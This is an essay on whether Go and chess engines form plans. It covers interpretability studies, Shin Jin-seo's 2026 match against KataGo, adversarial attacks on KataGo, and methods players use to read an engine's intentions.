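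In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found where a very similar network stores its plan. Certain channels in its memory each represent a direction. High activation at a square means that a box, or the player, will move in that direction when it reaches the square. Some of these channels predict moves more than ten steps away. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels can store the second push until the first is over.

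The researchers tested whether this memory matters by erasing what the plan channels had carried over from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could work out from a single observation. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the memory of the remaining channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent. There were fewer of these channels, but erasing the memory of an equal number of randomly chosen plan channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

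This is the clearest case so far of a network that keeps a plan from one step to the next. It is less clear whether the network is *committed* to the plan, in Bratman's sense. It might need its memory only because it cannot finish a long calculation in one step, much as KataGo keeps old visits to save work. The interventions by Bush and colleagues don't settle this, because they marked the short route as unused again at every step. A better test would be to change the plan once, without intervening again, and check whether the network keeps to the new route when the old one is still available and shorter.

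### How much of this is a plan?

The table compares the studies with what a plan requires, from representing future moves to keeping one goal across turns.

| Part of a plan | Chess | Sokoban | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network represents future moves | Shown in tactical puzzles | Shown | Not tested |
| These moves influence the present choice | Shown, though later layers can override them | Shown | Not tested directly; the ladder result is the nearest |
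| One goal groups several moves | Not tested | Visible in the routes from boxes to targets | Not tested |
| The network carries the plan to the next turn | Impossible in the version studied | Shown, in a network with a memory | Not tested |
| The network resists dropping the plan | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

A plan groups moves by a goal. A chess network that represents a knight move and a later rook move represents a sequence. To show that it also represents a goal, researchers would need to find something in the network that stays the same when the moves serving the goal change. In Go, that could be a feature that is active whenever Black is trying to make territory at the bottom, whether by chasing a group or by extending along the edge. Suppressing this feature should make all the moves that serve this aim less likely at once. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting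 Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) reports interpretable features linked to a chess model's plans, but a link of this kind does not meet that test.

Goals are much easier to find in Sokoban than in Go. The targets are marked on the grid and never move, and no opponent interferes. A Go player has to decide what to aim for, and the opponent can make that aim worthless on the next move. A network could therefore be good at planning routes to given targets without forming the kind of aim that a Go player tries to read.

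A Go network such as KataGo's or Leela Zero's has no memory like the Sokoban network's, so it would have to work out any aim again each turn. ResNets, the general type of network in Leela Zero, normally lack such a memory, but Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built on one. If a Go network worked this way, its aim would last only as long as the position and the few recent moves in its input kept leading the network to it.

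A researcher could test this in KataGo by taking positions from the middle of an attack and comparing the network's policy with and without the last five moves as input. If the network is more likely to continue the attack when given those moves, even where continuing is no better, that would be a small sign of persistence. Jenner and colleagues could not run a similar test in chess because they had adapted their network to work without past positions.

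There are good reasons to suspect that Go networks look ahead internally. Their policies are trained to match the results of a search, as the chess network's is, and Du and colleagues argue that general methods help more in Go than in chess because the Go board is larger and its stones are all alike. KataGo's switch to transformers may also make the chess experiments easier to repeat in Go. Ladders and life-and-death problems would be good places to start, since they often have one correct line. Most other Go positions have several moves of nearly equal value, so a method that relies on a single best continuation may miss lookahead there.

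So the general reason behind the 2020 judgement now looks weak. Training can produce a network that represents future moves and uses them, and part of the Sokoban network encodes how each push changes the position, which doesn't fit well with the description "model-blind". The forgotten puzzles also weaken the argument from missing dialogue, since they show that a network can contain a winning line that its chosen move doesn't reveal. Top players who study an engine's moves may therefore miss much of what its network has computed.

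The judgement about Go itself is still untested. It would be reasonable to think it more likely now than in 2020 that a Go network represents some future moves, at least in forcing sequences. There is hardly more reason than there was then to think that it keeps an aim from turn to turn and organises a whole stretch of the game around it, because the only network known to store anything like such an aim was built with a memory and given its targets.

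## What happened when players and engines misread each other

During a game, a player can't probe the engine's network and has only its moves and what they already know about the program. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, relied on both when he played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. The match, which most coverage treated as a test of strength, also provides a rare record of a professional who formed a view of an engine's purpose and changed his play because of it.

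### The match of July 2026

Shin took Black and started with two stones on the board, while White received half a point of komi. Nate Morse, the Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, values this head start at about 18 points. Shin had five hours per game and KataGo at most 20 seconds per move, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned commentary. KataGo did not search during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the handicap and the extra time as a way to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

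Shin had chosen the two-stone handicap himself. In an interview with Kim Eun-young (2026) for the newspaper Busan Ilbo the day after the match, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, he said that even with the handicap he had expected a hard match and had felt as if he were facing a wall. His confidence grew as he prepared.

He resigned the first game after 245 moves (Lee Bok-jin, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*) and won the other two. The table roughly measures how well he kept his head start by subtracting his winning margin from 18.5 points and dividing the difference by the number of moves he made, about half the total.

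| Game | Moves | Result for Shin | Head start lost | Lost per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Resigned | More than 18.5 points | More than 0.15 |
| 19 July | 290 | Won by 4.5 | 14 points | 0.10 |
| 21 July | 221 | Won by 11.5 | 7 points | 0.06 |

### Game one

KataGo's first move approached one of Black's corner stones from an unusual distance, on the fourth line with three empty points between them. Morse calls it move 3 because Black's two stones were already on the board.

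Morse recalls Shin saying in an interview that the move unsettled him. Shin took it as a sign that KataGo would look for moves to exploit him instead of the best moves, and he began too defensively. When KataGo then forced him to play more actively, he felt he had to make up for his earlier caution and overcorrected, diving into the centre and starting a fight. In Morse's experience, a person who fights an engine has already lost without realising it.

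Other accounts support parts of this. In *'신공지능' 신진서, AI 카타고에 반격…최종 3국서 승부 가린다*, a report for the daily Ilgan Sports, Lee Gun (2026) also says an unexpected early move shook Shin and cost him control of the game. Shin told Kim this game was the hardest of the three.

Live in the Future gives more weight to Shin's habits. It quotes him as saying after the match that he had "simply copied AI moves", and that this led to heavy fighting and frequent, easy losses. He lost only one game of the match, so "frequent" suggests he was also thinking of practice games. The two explanations are compatible. Copying engines may have drawn Shin into fights he could not win, and the strange opening may have led him to start one at a bad moment.

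So it is fairly certain that the move unsettled Shin. But the claim that he drew a specific conclusion about KataGo's plan depends on Morse's memory of an interview, which Morse introduces with "I think he said".

### Was KataGo playing to exploit him?

Shin's reading would have been partly right if KataGo had been using its handicap setting, the playout doubling advantage, which makes the network evaluate positions as the stronger side. Morse assumed at first that the setting was on, because the opening move looked so strange, but later in the same conversation he treated it as off. He said the organisers had toned down some of KataGo's handicap features for this first match, and that the following year they might turn on both the handicap mode and thinking during the opponent's turn.

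The organisers do not seem to have published the configuration, and there is some evidence against Morse's second view, that the setting was off. KataGo normally adjusts the setting automatically when there is a handicap, so somebody would have had to disable it. Morse also says that KataGo would almost never choose that opening move with the setting off. Still, his account of the plans for next year makes little sense if the setting was already on, so it was probably off and the move remains unexplained.

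Since KataGo is public, anyone could test this by placing the two black stones and running the same network several thousand times with the setting off and then on. If the move appeared once in 2,000 runs with the setting off and once in 40 with it on, that 50-fold difference might be enough to outweigh Morse's account.

Shin thought KataGo was trying to exploit him, but it had no model of him whether the setting was on or off. If the setting was off, KataGo only compared moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself. If it was on, KataGo was playing for a weaker opponent's mistakes, but it modeled that opponent as a KataGo with less time to search.

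Morse explains that the handicap mode favours aggressive moves that a weaker player can't fully work out. Such a player has to guess at a refutation or play passively, and both usually lose points. Shin defended too much, which gave KataGo this kind of gain whether or not it had chosen the move for that reason.

### What Shin did differently in games two and three

In the second game, according to Lee Gun, Shin steered early into a large joseki in the lower right corner and kept his lead past move 150. At move 160 he cut White's stones apart, which increased his lead in points but complicated the position. A fierce fight in the centre followed. Shin survived it and won the game after nearly five hours. Morse says nobody had survived such a fight against KataGo before.

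Live in the Future describes this game differently, saying that Shin "abandoned tactical fighting" and played defensively, but the cut at move 160 does not fit that description. The article uses the three results to argue that KataGo's advantage over Shin shrinks when he avoids fights, though it says that three games are too few to test the idea. Shin may also have improved because he had recovered from the shock of the first game.

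The argument fits the third game better. Morse found no move by Shin that he would call a mistake. Shin lost the seven points in small amounts, and he gave up many of them on purpose to make the rest of the game simpler. Shin told Kim that he became sure of winning before move 100, apparently in this game, because he did not expect the territories to change much and could lose a little and still win.

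Shin also told The Korea Economic Daily, according to Live in the Future, that even when AI falls behind, "it refuses to take low-probability gambits". A human professional who is far behind often plays an unsound move and hopes the opponent will answer it badly. KataGo's search finds the opponent's best replies, so it rates unsound moves poorly. Shin could therefore expect KataGo to let him simplify the game, when a human might have gambled to stop him.

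This is loosely a prediction about KataGo's intentions, and it seems to have been a good one. It is much narrower than "KataGo wants to win", but it doesn't identify any goal on the board, so Shin could use it without knowing KataGo's plan for a particular group. The prediction also depends on KataGo's settings. If next year's KataGo plays with its handicap mode on, it may well start the complications that Shin could rule out this time.

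Morse thinks Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games but had difficulty judging positions. Shin might calculate two quite different continuations, see that he is seven to nine points ahead in both, and be unable to tell which is better. KataGo can pick the better one, and it usually beats people through a long series of such choices, each worth perhaps a fifth of a point. These differences add up, though no single choice looks like an error.

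If Morse is right, much of an engine's play is hard to read because small differences in score decide its moves, and there need not be a hidden plan behind them. A person who sees KataGo turn away from an attack may follow every variation and still miss the fifth of a point that decided the choice.

### A joseki that KataGo could not know Shin had memorised

The joseki in game two was the flying knife, according to Go Magic. It is long and intricate, and Morse says professionals still trick one another in it after years of study. Shin had learned the correct responses from KataGo itself.

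A joseki needs two players, so it is hard to say who chose it. Lee Gun credits Shin with steering the game towards it. In Morse's account, KataGo "thought this was going to be really hard" for Shin, expected him to go wrong in the complications, and did not know that a person can memorise such a sequence.

The second half of Morse's explanation is correct, since KataGo's input doesn't include whether the opponent is human or has studied a particular corner. The first half reads an intention into the engine. With the handicap mode off, KataGo would not have favored a sequence for being difficult for Shin. It would have played the same moves if it rated them best against an equal opponent. With the mode on, Morse's explanation would be closer to the truth, because the network would have learned that weaker opponents often fail in complicated fights. But it would have misjudged Shin, who was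 as good as KataGo in that corner and weaker elsewhere.

The long sequence also helped Shin because a player with a large lead wants the board to fill up before the lead is gone. If a memorised joseki covers 25 of Black's moves, and Black would otherwise lose 0.15 points on each (roughly the rate at which Shin lost his head start in game one), the joseki saves 3.75 points, compared with Shin's winning margin of 4.5.

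A human opponent who knew Shin's study habits might have recognised his plan and left the joseki early for a slightly inferior variation that Shin had not memorised. KataGo's search could not find that reason to deviate, because it evaluates both players' moves with the same network. The engine therefore misread Shin in this game, and helped him carry out his plan by staying in the joseki.

### How amateurs learned to surround KataGo

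A strong engine that leaves a weak group undefended usually has an answer to an attack, so people tend to assume that it does. But in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo sometimes leaves a group undefended because its network wrongly evaluates the group as safe.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. When this adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Unlike KataGo, it therefore had a model of its particular opponent. An early version won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too soon under the computer rules that decided the game. A later version won without relying on that technicality.

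The winning method takes more than 100 moves. The adversary makes a small living group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, playing elsewhere in between. Once cut off, the ring must make two eyes or capture something to survive, but KataGo's network evaluates it as safe, so KataGo passes up repeated chances to save it. KataGo's search finds the capture too late to prevent it, and the loss of so many stones decides the game.

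The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo searched more deeply, at ten million visits per move, it still lost roughly seven games in ten.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Scientific American reports that human amateurs could beat it, and that people could understand its trick and use it against KataGo. One of the researchers, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server without computer help during play.

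The immediate cause was a bad evaluation, and KataGo would have defended the ring if its network had evaluated the danger correctly. A human player might also have noticed the danger from the opponent's behaviour, since someone who sees stone after stone placed around a group that looks safe will eventually wonder why. A player following William Cobb's advice in *Hand Conversation*, to assume that every move has a point and to look for it, would have recounted the ring's liberties well before the end. KataGo evaluates the position after a move without inferring the move's purpose, so if the evaluation is wrong, the opponent's odd moves don't prompt a check.

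Later defences helped less than the researchers had hoped. Scientific American describes three that they tested in 2024, each against an adversary trained afresh to defeat it:

| Defence | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training | 91% |
| Researchers trained KataGo and its attackers against each other for nine rounds | 81% |
| Researchers built a new engine on a vision transformer, a different type of network | 78% |

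The last result suggests that KataGo's recent switch to transformers will not by itself remove the weakness.

Morse says that the known trick will fail against KataGo today because continued training on such positions has more or less fixed the weakness. This is compatible with the 2024 results, in which the defended engines also resisted the old attack but lost to new ones. Morse expects that many other patterns of error remain, most of them harder for people to understand than a ring of stones. Shin did not use the trick, and Morse thinks it would have been a pity if he had.

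### Can people tell an engine by its moves?

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen listed seemingly inconsistent play as a sign of cheating. If engine play lacks a readable plan, experienced players should be able to recognize it in an anonymous game. The nearest thing to evidence for this in their paper is two annotated games in which they suspected engine help. This evidence is weak because nobody knows whether the suspects cheated, and the suspicion came mainly from signs other than inconsistency, such as the four white moves that matched KataGo's choice.

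Shin's figures show how hard it is to interpret such matches. According to Live in the Future, a 2022 study in the Korean Baduk League found that his moves agreed with KataGo's first choice 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for professionals. If an arbiter chose four of Shin's moves in advance, the chance that all four matched would be 0.375⁴, or about 2 per cent, assuming the matches were independent. But someone who looks for matches after the game can choose from all of his moves. If he made 100, about 37 would match, so it would not be surprising to find four striking ones among them.

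The average loss per move has a similar problem. In the third game of his match, Shin lost about 0.06 points per move, compared with 0.16 for one of the suspects. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Shin's subtracts any points that KataGo lost. Even so, this measure makes the world's best player look more like an engine than the suspect, so it cannot identify engines without accounting for the player's strength.

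Top players have faced such suspicions. The Asia Business Daily's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* covers a 2022 controversy over whether an opponent who beat Shin had help from an engine. An unexpected defeat of the favourite can also raise suspicion, so suspicion alone isn't evidence that the moves revealed an engine's help.

During the 2026 match, some viewers had the opposite doubt, whether an engine's moves were really its own. Everybody knew that White was KataGo, and viewers at home were running KataGo themselves, often with more time per move. Their copies rated other moves higher in the fight in game two, which Morse says some found "a little suspicious". The difference was most likely due to search time and settings. If people running the same engine can't be sure that its moves are its own, they can hardly tell from the moves whether a player has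 a plan.

No controlled study seems to have tested whether people can distinguish engine games from human games in Go, or how well players of different strengths predict an engine's moves. In the closest study, by van Opheusden and colleagues, observers of four-in-a-row games did only slightly better than chance at telling people from the model. A strong Go engine may be easier to recognise because it plays far better than people.

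The main difficulty for a study in Go would be separating an engine's plans from its strength, since judges might identify KataGo correctly just because it plays so well. A fair test would use an engine weakened to the level of the human players, or human games of such high quality that strength gives no clue. It would also need many judgements, because a few anecdotes about strange moves can't settle the question. If the true rate of success were 55 per cent, a researcher would need nearly 800 judgements for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from guessing at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

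### What players say about the missing dialogue

Without such a study, most of the evidence is still testimony, and more has accumulated since 2020. Lee Sedol's comparison of AlphaGo to a wall is the best-known statement that something is missing. The Asia Business Daily reports that in the same interview he likened learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet. An answer sheet gives the right move but no reason for it, so his complaint covers study as well as play.

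Lee is more positive in Google's *8 years later* (2024), where he writes that students can learn far more by studying games AI has played and that people can make great progress in partnership with it. Google owns the company that built AlphaGo, so harsh criticism was unlikely to appear on its blog. But the two statements need not conflict, because a student can learn a great deal from an answer sheet without having a conversation with it.

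Morse, a teacher rather than a professional, describes something close to Lee's wall in handicap games against engines. He says the player with the handicap is "playing against time and space" more than against an opponent, and has to smooth over problems and make sure nothing goes badly wrong while the board fills up. By this account, a person can beat an engine without engaging with its plan, and Shin's third game looks much like that. Part of this would also be true against a much stronger human, though, because the weaker side in any handicap game starts with a lead to protect.

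Morse also gives some evidence on the other side. He calls KataGo "just a Go player", a very good one that makes mistakes like everybody else. In commentaries on his own championship games, Shin has sometimes argued that a move KataGo recommends is an error, which he could only do if KataGo's moves made some sense to him.

Shin has probably worked harder than anyone else to understand KataGo. According to Live in the Future, he studies with it every morning, moving stones around to work out the reasons for its suggestions, and calls this "almost like an ascetic practice". Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4* quotes his book, where he distinguishes the "blue spot", the engine's top recommendation, from a truly brilliant move, which must go beyond what the engine has calculated. After the match he told Kim that AI is something to understand rather than imitate.

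Shin's experience suggests that a person can learn to anticipate an engine to a useful degree, but he learned mostly at home, where he could try a move, see KataGo's evaluation and take the move back. During the match, KataGo learned nothing about him. His games are not an example of the mutual exchange Egri-Nagy and Törmänen had in mind, in which each player infers the other's plan and adjusts to it.

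Morse says that when top players face each other, they no longer apply most of what they learn from playing engines and go back to playing the person across the board.

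## Asking an engine what it intends

Anyone with an analysis program can study KataGo as Shin Jin-seo does at home, by trying moves and watching the evaluation. But Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out in *The Game Is Not over Yet* that an engine can't explain its moves beyond giving a winning chance and perhaps a score estimate. Players therefore have to turn a question about purpose into one they can answer with these numbers.

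### What the analysis shows

The principal variation shows the moves an engine expects to follow its own, so it is the obvious place to look for a plan. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen find it most useful when the player had thought of the engine's idea but missed a key later move that makes it work. More often, they say, the engine chooses a move based on a judgment of the whole board that is difficult to explain in human terms. The variation may then contain no single move that explains the choice.

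The variation quickly becomes less reliable as it goes on. Suppose the engine has given its preferred move 5,000 visits, and each later move in the variation gets 60 per cent of the visits of the move before it. The fifth move then has about 650 visits and the tenth only about 50. Errors also accumulate. If each of ten moves had an 80 per cent chance of being the engine's choice after a full search, there would be only an 11 per cent chance that all ten were right.

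According to dfan, Go players find it harder than chess players to ignore the end of a variation, because Go programs draw the moves on the board instead of writing them in notation. He suggests showing only the moves in the variation that the engine has visited a reasonable number of times. A player can also step through the variation and let the engine search again at each move.

A player can learn more from the ownership map by comparing the maps for two moves, which shows where on the board their effects differ. If a black stone at the bottom mainly improves Black's figures on the right side, it probably affects a group there. The figures are averages, so a value near zero on a group often means that the group could live or die, not that the players will share the area. Some programs simplify the map. The territory display in GoYomi's *9×9 Go with an AI coach*, a free program for learners,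 puts a small square on each group that the coach classifies as dead.

The score lead measures a difference in points. Morse told Lantz that this estimate made KataGo more useful for teaching than any earlier engine, because people also judge a game by counting points. But a player can't tell from a two-point gain where the points came from.

### The pass test

Go players often work out what a move threatens by imagining that the opponent ignores it. To do this with an engine, the player enters a pass for the side to move, and the engine shows what the other side would play as its second move in a row.

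Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022), in *The Cost of Passing*, turned the idea into a measure:

cost of passing = μ(s) − μ(pass(s))

Here s is the position and μ is the expected score for the player to move. The cost is the number of points this player loses by passing. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen use it to measure how urgent a move is, but the pass also makes the engine show the follow-up.

A pass usually loses points even when there is no threat, so the player needs to know how large a loss is normal. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used KataGo and found that a pass on an empty board loses about 12 points. The usual loss is about 10 to 13 points early in the game and 7 to 12 in the middle game, and a loss below 7 usually indicates the endgame. Once the game is over, a pass loses nothing. A loss of 25 points in the middle game is therefore strong evidence of a threat, but a loss of 9 is within the normal range.

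When the point loss is unusually high for only one player, that player is facing a threat, and when it is high for both, they are in a fight. In one fighting game of 307 moves between two KataGo networks, the loss averaged 12.83 points per move, which is more than is usual for most of a game.

The measure can also be used to define *sente*, the initiative. A player has sente when passing would lose the usual amount, because several moves are then about equally good and the player is free to choose among them. Sente is worth half of what a pass loses, because a pass takes the initiative from one player and gives it to the other.

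The player should enter an actual pass rather than just switch the side to move, because engines take the game's history into account. The test also doubles the number of positions to analyse.

It detects only threats, which is a more serious limitation for reading intentions. AlphaGo's repair at move 80 of its first game against Lee Sedol may have made no immediate threat. If the opponent passes after such a move, they may lose no more than a pass usually loses, and the engine's follow-up may be elsewhere on the board. In that case the player can go back one turn and enter a pass instead of the repair. The opponent's best continuation then shows what the repair prevented.

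### One position from question to answer

Suppose an engine playing Black has been attacking a white group on the right side. The group has one eye and needs another. Black then makes a quiet move at the bottom, some distance away, and White wonders whether Black has given up the attack.

| What White does | Black's lead |
|---|---|
| Lets the engine analyse the bottom move | 3.0 points |
| Goes back and has Black attack the group's eye space instead | 1.8 points |
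| Keeps the bottom stone and passes for White | 27.0 points |

The first two results show that the bottom move is 1.2 points better than attacking directly, but not why. White loses 24 points by passing, at least twice what a pass usually loses in the middle game, so the bottom stone threatens something large.

After the pass, the engine's first choice for Black is the eye space on the right. White compares the ownership maps and finds that 20 points in and around the group have changed from an average of −0.8 to 0.9 for Black, a swing of 1.7 on each point, or 34 in total. White gets about 10 of them back elsewhere, because White will now move first there instead of Black, which leaves the 24.

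Before Black had the stone at the bottom, the same attack on the eye space failed because White could make a second eye in that direction. With the stone in place, the attack kills White's group, so playing that stone continued the attack from further away.

White still doesn't know whether the engine prefers the bottom move because of the threat, since the move may also gain territory. To find out, White returns to the position before the move, adds a white stone that makes the group safe, and lets the engine choose again for Black. The engine now rates the bottom move 4 points worse than a move in the corner. The added stone could have had other effects, so White makes the group safe in a different way. The result is similar, so Black would have played elsewhere if the group had already been safe.

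### Stating a theory first

White now needs to reply, and can make the second eye either inside the group or while pushing into the bottom. Morse's way of studying with KataGo suits this kind of choice. He states a theory about a position and uses it to predict a change in the score, for instance that a certain way of playing will gain half a point. He then checks the prediction. If KataGo shows a loss of 3 points instead, he tries to work out why and refines the theory.

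White might expect the push to be better by a point or so, because both replies save the group but the push also reduces the bottom. The engine puts Black ahead by 4.5 points after the inside move and 3.0 after the push, which fits this theory. If the push had turned out worse, White would have learned that either the bottom mattered less than expected or the group was still in danger, and could have used another pass test to find out which.

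Morse warns that a player who looks at the engine's answers first can no longer come up with a question. He also thinks weaker players have become far too confident that a move is right just because it matches KataGo's choice. GoYomi has a setting for this problem that hides the coach's move after a mistake so that the learner can try again.

A correct prediction can still come from a wrong theory. The push might be better because it leaves White a useful threat later, not because it reduces the bottom. White can distinguish between these explanations by testing a case where they lead to different predictions, such as how the score changes if Black first removes the threat.

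### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

All these methods depend on a person thinking of the right question. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find ideas in a chess engine without deciding beforehand what to look for. The paper defines a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that optimises for one or more concepts, where "deliberate" means there is an underlying reason.

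In one chess example, AlphaZero appears to abandon an attack. White's queen and rooks are well placed against a weakened black king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

The method takes pairs of continuations from AlphaZero's search: the line it prefers and an inferior one. At each step it records the activations in one of the network's layers, then looks for a direction v in these numbers that separates the two lines:

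v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the inferior one. The direction must satisfy the inequality, and the method favours directions that use few of the network's activations. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality if AlphaZero is trying to avoid something. They leave out pairs of lines with similar evaluations and visit counts, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

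Many directions found this way could be useless, so the researchers filtered them. They showed another AI system example positions for each concept and kept the concepts that helped it learn to play such positions. Random directions did not help. They also kept only concepts that seemed missing from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved positions that called for the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and solved further positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the second set of positions than in the first.

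This is encouraging, but the study describes no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of positions without the teaching. The players could have improved through practice with the unusual type of puzzle, by learning to distrust the natural move, or by chance. If the teaching did nothing and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve in one out of 16 such studies. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study "preliminary" and its scale small.

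The grandmasters learned from examples because the researchers found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. The researchers describe the concept behind the queen move only roughly, as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. In the discussion where dfan explained the principal variation, a player called Knotwilg recalls that Japanese and Korean Go professionals often taught by showing positions because they, too, had trouble putting their understanding into words. A grandmaster may have grasped AlphaZero's reason without being able to state it, or may have learned only to recognise positions where that kind of move works. The scores measure only agreement with AlphaZero's moves, so they can't be used to tell which of these happened.

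### What professionals have learned

Go professionals have been learning from engines on a much larger scale. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. For each move, according to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations and compared the winning chance after the human's move with that after the engine's. These simulations add up to the 58 billion game patterns mentioned in City University of Hong Kong's *Unleashing human potential*.

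The quality of players' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from earlier games sooner. After 2017, the first move that made a game's sequence different from every earlier game in the records usually came by move 35. Such new moves had been worse on average than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but were better afterwards.

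Professionals have learned better moves, but it is harder to tell whether they have learned the reasons for them. Karlsson, in an essay on the study, says about 40 per cent of the improvement came from moves players could have memorised. The researchers concluded that memorisation does not fully explain the rise in quality and is unlikely to explain the rise in new moves.

tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, who plays in tournaments, disagrees. The improvement came in the first 60 moves, and play after that didn't get better. By this player's count, a typical game requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and they matter much less than the later ones. If professionals understood the engine's reasons, some of that understanding should help them in the middle game.

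The researchers had tested for this by checking whether the improvement persisted after a player left the probably memorised sequences or played a new move. tuesdaybornwhale finds none of their tests convincing. There is at least one good reason to doubt the test based on new moves, because a move counts as new if it appears in no earlier recorded game, even if the player learned it the night before from KataGo's first choice.

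The lack of improvement after move 60 is also inconclusive, because openings recur often enough for a player to study the same ideas many times, while middle-game positions are nearly all different. A professional might understand why engines invade corners early but gain nothing from that understanding in a fight at move 120.

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard patterns that professionals played from 2003 to 2021 and found that AI advanced their knowledge but made their play less diverse. This is compatible with the increase in new moves, because many players can adopt the same new move. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train daily by reproducing KataGo's suggestions instead of developing their own style.

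*AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Kim, 2026) quotes a top player who says that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about developing "a gut feeling". Another interviewee says the best players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the engine's moves. Morse is more optimistic. He thinks players now memorise fewer long openings, and that those who know how an engine approaches an opening can outplay an opponent without knowing the exact sequence.

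A direct test would be to change one distant stone in well-known opening positions so that the engine's usual move becomes a mistake. Players who know why the move works should notice that it no longer does, while those who have only memorised it will play it anyway. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe the same weakness in memorised sequences, where one deviation by the opponent can leave a player unsure what to do next.

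### Useful stories and true ones

Even when a professional can give a reason for an engine's move, it may be a human reason and not the engine's. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen accept this, since they want new narratives of winning plans whether or not the engines contain the plans. Their position makes sense for teaching, because people remember a plan more easily than 30 separate moves, and a player who knows what the moves are supposed to achieve can use that knowledge to choose a reply when the opponent does something unexpected.

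The objection is that an explanation can fit the moves without describing what produced them. This was true of Morse's first account of KataGo's game against itself and of the first explanation that Fan, Gu and Zhou found for AlphaGo's move 136.

A story is useful only if it predicts what the engine will do. Its author should write down predictions for positions that weren't used to make up the story, then compare their accuracy with that of a simple rival, such as the guess that the engine will keep playing in the same area. In the example above, the story that Black played at the bottom to threaten the group on the right predicted that Black would play elsewhere if the group were safe, and the engine did.

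Passing this test doesn't show that the explanation is true of the engine. OmegaGo, the imaginary table of perfect moves, could pass it without evaluating any threat, because it would have a separate entry for the position in which the group is safe. To find out whether the threat produced the move, someone has to change the engine's computation while keeping the board the same.

With KataGo, a user can start by excluding Black's killing move from the search for the first few turns. If the estimate for the bottom move then falls from 3.0 points to below the 1.8 of the direct attack, the engine's preference depended on that threat. If it hardly falls, the explanation may be false, or the network may have recognised the danger to the group without searching. To find out which, the user would have to intervene in the network itself, as researchers have done with future moves in chess. *Bridging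 the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the AlphaZero work, includes a test of this kind, which amplifies a concept inside the network to check whether the network uses it or merely contains it.

Passing such a test would show that the threat was a reason for this one move. For the engine to have a lasting plan, the same intervention would also have to affect the later moves that supposedly serve that plan.

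For most players, a useful story about what the engine intends is enough, but they can't tell in advance where it will fail. Assuming that a group is safe because a strong engine left it undefended works well in nearly every game against KataGo, but it was wrong about the ring of stones that amateurs learned to surround.

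## Engines built to be followed by people

KataGo's training gives no extra reward for moves that a person can follow. This matters for Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's third assertion, that a person and an engine cannot have a higher-level discussion on the board, because they relied on reports from top players who had faced engines built to win. Other researchers have built programs that imitate people, share a side with a weaker player, announce their moves or explain them, though mostly in games other than Go.

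### Predictable moves and legible moves

A person working beside a robot arm has to guess what it is reaching for. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that make this easier. Motion is predictable if someone who knows the goal would have expected it. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the motion. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

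predictability: P(moves | goal)

legibility: P(goal | moves)

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) scores both predictability and legibility. Predictability is the average log-likelihood of each step, given the real goal. Legibility is the probability that an observer assigns to the real goal after each step, with more weight on the early steps because recognising the goal at the end is of little use.

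Moving as an observer expects can conflict with revealing the goal early, as experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed. A robot arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups moves as expected, but for most of the way it could be heading for either. If it swings out to one side, the observer knows sooner which cup it will take, though the movement looks odd.

Suppose Black is chasing a white group because Black wants the bottom of the board, but White thinks Black is equally likely to want to kill the group. Black can either press the group from below or extend along the bottom. In this example, with invented figures, 50 per cent of players who wanted the bottom would press from below, as would 40 per cent of those who wanted to kill. 20 per cent of players who wanted the bottom would extend, but only 2 per cent of those who wanted to kill would.

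| Black's move | Predictability | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Press from below | 0.50 | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 56% |
| Extend along the bottom | 0.20 | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 91% |

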